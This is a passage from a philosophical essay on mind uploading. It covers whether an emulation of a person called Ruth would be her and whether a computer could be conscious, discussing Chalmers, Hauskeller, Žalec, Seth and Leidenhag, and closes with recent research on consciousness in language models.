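Christians who object to uploading on these grounds face a similar problem. Suppose Ruth dies, her body decays, and God raises someone with her memories at the resurrection. An omnipotent God could presumably make two such people. Olson also compares resurrection with uploading, finding it hard to see in either case how a person who has been destroyed could continue to exist somewhere else.

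In *Digital Immortality?* (2023), Roland Chia, a theologian in Singapore, says that ten uploads of a woman would be ten people exactly like her, but none of them would be her. He thinks the resurrection avoids this difficulty because the resurrected body will be numerically the same body that died. He follows Gregory of Nyssa, who thought that the soul, with God's help, would gather the body's scattered parts, and Aquinas, who added that God would supply whatever was missing.

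Reassembling a thing's original parts is not enough to restore the same thing. Weber argues that if we collected all the original matter of a ruined Michelangelo statue and arranged it as before, we would have a replica. Because bodies replace their matter, God could in principle assemble two Ruths, one from the atoms she had at ten and another from those she had at eighty.

The soul helps more, because it gives a reason to favour one candidate over the other. If Ruth's soul survives her death and God joins it to one body, that body is hers and any other is a copy. An advocate of uploading could believe in souls too, but would need a reason to think that a soul moves with the uploaded file. As Weir observes, theists can rely on God to bring them to the next world, while transhumanists have to rely on natural science. Only people who accept both God and the soul have this advantage. A Christian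 materialist such as Corcoran has to find some other link between the person who died and the one who rises.

Chia also quotes Jürgen Moltmann, who held that when the parts of a person disintegrate, the whole shape of her life remains in God's relationship to her. This is uncomfortably close to the pattern view, except that God, rather than a hard drive, preserves the pattern. A believer may trust God never to raise two Ruths from the same life, but that would not explain why the one God did raise was Ruth.

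## Whether a computer could have a mind

So far we have assumed that Ruth's emulation is conscious. If it is not, nobody wakes up in Oslo, and it hardly matters whether the emulation is Ruth. Consciousness here means awareness or subjective experience. In *Mind and Consciousness*, Taliaferro counts vivid dreams as conscious, so someone can be conscious while lying still and not responding to anyone. Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the hurt of a burn.

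### Functions, programs and materials

Advocates of uploading usually rely on functionalism. Functionalists define pain as whatever state injury normally causes and that makes a person wince, complain and avoid the cause. This definition mentions neither neurons nor computers. Digestion can also be defined by its function, which is to break food down into molecules that the body can absorb. An artificial stomach could do this, but a computer program could not.

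According to the computational theory of mind, thinking is a form of computation, in which a system moves from one state to the next by following rules. If this is true of the whole mind, a computer that runs the right program thinks, rather than just predicting what a thinker would do. Some people accept the theory for reasoning but not for feeling.

Substrate independence is the claim that a mind can exist in any material that supports the right organisation. Most functionalists accept it because they think different materials can do the same job, an idea philosophers call multiple realizability. But someone can accept substrate independence without believing that ordinary computers could be conscious. Defenders of the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory hold that consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole. They think an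 artificial device wired like a brain might be conscious, but a conventional computer simulating the same brain would not be, because its circuits affect one another in a much simpler way.

Žalec (2025), in *The Plausibility of Mind Uploading*, also distinguishes the claim that the mind is independent of its present material from the claim that its structure makes it independent. He notes that writers often call the independence claim "dualism", which is confusing because most advocates of uploading are materialists. They can agree with Cannon that every mind needs some physical basis and deny only that this basis has to be biological. Uploading to an ordinary computer requires the stronger claim that a running program supplies the right organisation and that this is enough for experience.

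### Chalmers's fading qualia

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers gives the best-known argument that organisation is enough for experience. Like those who argue that a person would survive uploading, he uses gradual replacement, but he asks whether there would be any experience rather than whose it would be.

Suppose surgeons replace Ruth's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to signals just as the neurons did, so her behavior stays the same throughout. If her original brain has experiences and the fully silicon brain has none, her experiences must disappear during the replacement.

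Ruth's experiences might vanish all at once, between some Bₖ and Bₖ₊₁. A single neuron would then make the difference between a rich inner life and none, and Chalmers doubts that nature contains such a brute jump. Or they might fade, so that halfway through, Ruth might watch a football match and experience the bright red shirts as the palest pink. She would still say they were bright red, because the signals that control her speech have not changed. Chalmers finds it very implausible that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong about what she is experiencing. He concludes that the silicon brain would be conscious too.

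At most, this shows that the silicon brain would have some experience. To show that its experience would be the same as Ruth's, Chalmers imagines a silicon copy of one of her visual circuits, with a switch that puts either the copy or the original in control. If the copy produced blue where the neurons produced red, each flip of the switch would make a tomato change colour before her eyes without her noticing.

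Chalmers doesn't think that a mindless duplicate is logically impossible. He thinks that the laws of nature in our world connect experience with organisation.

People can be badly wrong about their experience. Some patients blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers can reply that their brains no longer work normally, whereas Ruth's does. A harder problem is that the thought experiment guarantees that her reports stay the same. Someone who believes that experience depends on living cells would expect her to keep praising the red shirts even as her experience of red faded. Chalmers shows that this view has a strange consequence, but its defenders can accept it.

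He also argues from metabolism, as Žalec reports. The body constantly replaces its matter without any noticeable change in experience, so artificial replacement might make no difference either. But metabolism replaces carbon with carbon, so it shows only that experience doesn't depend on particular atoms. Experience might still depend on a particular kind of material.

Even if Chalmers is right about the chips, uploading goes a step further. Each chip is a physical object that sends signals to others, while an ordinary computer stores the emulated neurons as numbers in memory and updates them. Chalmers thinks the computer can still have the brain's causal organisation, but Tononi and his followers deny this.

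### Hauskeller's doubt

Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, sees little reason to suppose that an exact functional copy of a brain would have experience. In an example he takes from the philosopher Ned Block, the people of China follow instructions that make them interact as the neurons in a brain do. If functionalism is true, the population as a whole should have a mind. Hauskeller thinks this looks absurd but does not treat it as a refutation, since nobody has tried it. In his view, whether a mind can exist without its biological substrate is an empirical question that can only be answered by building an accurate emulation and seeing what happens.

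But an accurate emulation of Ruth would say it was conscious whether or not it experienced anything. Hauskeller thinks we have no reason to expect a conscious emulation until we encounter a mind in something other than a living body, but he does not explain how we would recognise such a mind.

Leidenhag also doubts that a conscious emulation would have the same experiences as the original. He cites Jorge Luis Borges and the philosopher Arthur Danto, who described artworks that are indistinguishable as objects but mean different things. In Borges's story, a modern writer composes passages that match *Don Quixote* word for word but differ in meaning from what Cervantes wrote. This argument works better for meaning than for feeling, because what a sentence means may well depend on who wrote it and when, but it is much less clear that the feeling of a toothache depends on similar facts about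 its origin.

Hauskeller is more persuasive when he distinguishes awareness from information. A file that records everything about Ruth's brain isn't aware of anything while it sits on a disk. Functionalists can agree, since they expect a mind only when the program runs, but they still have to explain why running it should be enough for awareness.

Hauskeller even questions whether the brain produces the mind. Brain damage could impair the mind without the brain being its source, just as painting a window black stops us from seeing through it although the window does not produce our sight. He prefers the philosopher Alva Noë's view that consciousness belongs to the whole animal as it acts in its environment. If so, even the most detailed brain scan would leave out much of what a mind needs.

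### Living bodies

Žalec agrees that a mind needs more than a brain. One of his reasons, taken from the philosopher Georg Gasser, is that every conscious being we know of is alive. This is some evidence about machines, but not strong evidence, because until the twentieth century everything that could play chess was also alive.

The philosopher John Searle tried to explain why life might matter to having a mind by pointing out that nobody expects a computer simulation of photosynthesis to make sugar. He saw no better reason to expect a simulation of a brain to make a mind. This is a good reply to the claim that simulating a thing always reproduces it, but some simulations do reproduce what they simulate. A simulated pocket calculator, for example, really adds. Searle's examples do not settle whether consciousness is more like sugar or more like addition.

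The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio holds that the core of consciousness lies in the brain's continuous mapping of the body's internal state. Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and philosopher, describes a basic feeling of being alive, which is present in hunger, thirst or dozing in the sun, and argues that it requires vital processes throughout the organism. Both views give strong reasons not to emulate a brain by itself. A functionalist could answer that mapping the body is a function like any other and that the body could be emulated too. Fuchs would reject this because he thinks experience requires an actual living body.

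Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, defends a similar position in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He doubts that computation is enough for consciousness, and argues that brains have no clean division between software and hardware. This casts doubt on the first step of Chalmers's thought experiment. If a neuron's signalling can't be separated from how it keeps itself alive, a chip might have to be rather like a living cell to do everything the neuron does. Seth thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present path, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

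Žalec also cites the scientists Dirk Schulze-Makuch and Louis Irwin, who think life without carbon is unlikely under Earth-like conditions. Their claim counts against conscious machines only if consciousness requires life.

Žalec's other main argument comes from phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. Phenomenologists distinguish the body as a physical object from the lived body, through which a person perceives and acts. The two can differ, since some people feel pain in an arm that has been amputated. Žalec thinks it would be very hard to upload a lived body. But phantom pain also suggests that people can keep feeling a body part after losing it, which offers some hope to those who want to give uploads virtual bodies.

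Žalec admits that Fuchs's criticism does not defeat what he calls structural functionalism, the view that a mind is a structure that might survive a change of material. He still concludes that nobody could replicate a human mind on a digital medium. His evidence is a better reason to doubt uploading than to call it impossible.

### Leidenhag on mind and nature

Any implications of Leidenhag's work for conscious computers have to be inferred. He comes closest to addressing functionalism in *The mysterianism of Owen Flanagan's normative mind science* (2018). Flanagan, an American philosopher, treats mental states as functional states, much as walking and breathing are functions of the body, and hopes to explain experiences by matching them with brain activity. Leidenhag objects that the matches would not explain why brain activity gives rise to experience at all. He adds that Flanagan accepts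 the possibility of zombies, creatures physically identical to us but without consciousness. If they are possible, physical facts alone do not guarantee experience.

Chalmers also thinks zombies are conceivable, yet he expects a silicon brain to be conscious because of the laws of nature. Leidenhag's objection counts against physicalism, but it leaves open the possibility that these laws would make an emulation conscious, even though it shares only the brain's organisation. In *From emergence theory to panpsychism* (2016), he calls multiple realizability "ontologically neutral" and denies that it can show that mental properties have causal powers of their own. If he is right about its neutrality, someone could presumably believe in silicon minds and still be a dualist or a panpsychist.

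People sometimes say that consciousness will emerge once computers become complex enough. Leidenhag (2019), in *Does naturalism make room for teleology?*, criticises a similar claim by the philosopher Donald Crosby, who thinks that purposes emerge when matter becomes sufficiently complex. Leidenhag asks how Crosby can show that these purposes are purely natural if nobody could predict them even from full knowledge of the matter. And if they get all their causal power from matter, they seem to add nothing to what the matter already causes. By the same reasoning, saying that consciousness will emerge does not explain how a computer could become conscious. But brains raise the same difficulty and are conscious, so the difficulty cannot show that computers are not.

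Leidenhag recommends Thomas Nagel's proposal that purpose is a fundamental feature of nature. He develops it using the philosopher David Oderberg's distinction between living things, which act to maintain and repair themselves, and inorganic things, which have no goals of their own. Inorganic things can still have functions, as evaporation does in the water cycle. On this view, a computer would probably have functions but no goals. A robot that sought out power and repaired itself would be hard to classify. Leidenhag's position is close to the biological accounts, though he does not say that consciousness requires goals. He returned to the debate in *Mind and Purpose in Nature* (2024), a reply to Crosby's book on the evolution of purposive goals and values.

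The panpsychism Leidenhag proposes in *Naturalizing God?* might seem more open to the possibility of machine minds. On this view, every physical entity has an experiential dimension, which would include silicon chips. A panpsychist therefore cannot reject conscious computers by arguing that silicon is wholly mindless.

Panpsychism alone doesn't settle whether a computer could have a mind. A heap of sand does not have a mind just because each grain has some trace of experience. *Mental Chemistry* (2012) addresses this "combination problem", the difficulty of understanding how parts with experiential qualities could make up one conscious mind. A computer might have a mind if the right organisation can combine such parts, but not if only a living body can.

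### Survival and machine consciousness

The table combines two questions: whether the right organisation is enough for consciousness, and whether the pattern view of persons is true. It covers only the case where the emulation captures everything relevant in Ruth's brain and an ordinary computer can have the right organisation.

| Organisation suffices for consciousness? | Pattern view true? | Does an uploaded person survive? | Could a machine be conscious? |
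|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Not by copying; a new conscious person begins | Yes |
| No | Yes | Her pattern continues, perhaps without any experience | Only if it has whatever else consciousness requires |
| No | No | No | Only if it has whatever else consciousness requires |

The copying argument concerns only survival. Olson accepts it, but in his kidnapping example he still supposes that an emulation could suffer as much as he could. Someone who agrees with him should not expect to survive by uploading, but should still think it wrong to torture an upload.

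Objections to functionalism threaten both hopes. If they are right, an emulation of Ruth might have no experiences, which would leave her no future to enjoy, and AI programs could not become conscious through their organisation alone. Engineers might still be able to build a conscious machine by including living tissue, for example, if that supplies what is missing. In the third case, a strict defender of the pattern view could say that Ruth had survived without being conscious, but this is not the kind of survival she hoped for.

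### Language models

Developers train a large language model mainly on enormous quantities of text, from which it learns to predict what comes next. Its organisation does not copy that of any brain, so it is not a brain emulation, and Chalmers's argument about chips doesn't apply to it. Functionalism alone does not imply that the model is conscious, because a functionalist still has to say which functions matter and show that the model performs them. A chatbot trained on Ruth's letters would not be an upload of her, however well it imitated her tone.

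Asking a model whether it is conscious is not much help, since it has learned from people who constantly describe their experiences. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues propose looking at how the system works instead. They use neuroscientific theories of consciousness to derive features that a conscious system should have if a given theory is true. According to global workspace theory, for instance, information becomes conscious when it enters a store of limited capacity that makes it available to many specialised processes at once, so an assessor would look for such a store in the AI system. Finding one should raise our confidence that the system is conscious, but only as far as we trust the theory. Someone who agrees with Seth that life is essential to consciousness would learn little from it.

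In *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey tested whether models' reports about themselves have any basis in their internal activity. He inserted the pattern for a particular concept into a model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials under the most favourable settings. This suggests that some self-reports have a real internal cause, though an unreliable one. It does not show that the model feels anything, and Lindsey does not claim that it does.

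Researchers at Rethink Priorities combined evidence from a range of competing views of consciousness in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026). They found that the evidence was against 2024 language models being conscious, but not decisively, and much less strongly than it was against simpler AI systems being conscious. Newer models often work for long periods as agents, so an assessment of them could reach a different result.
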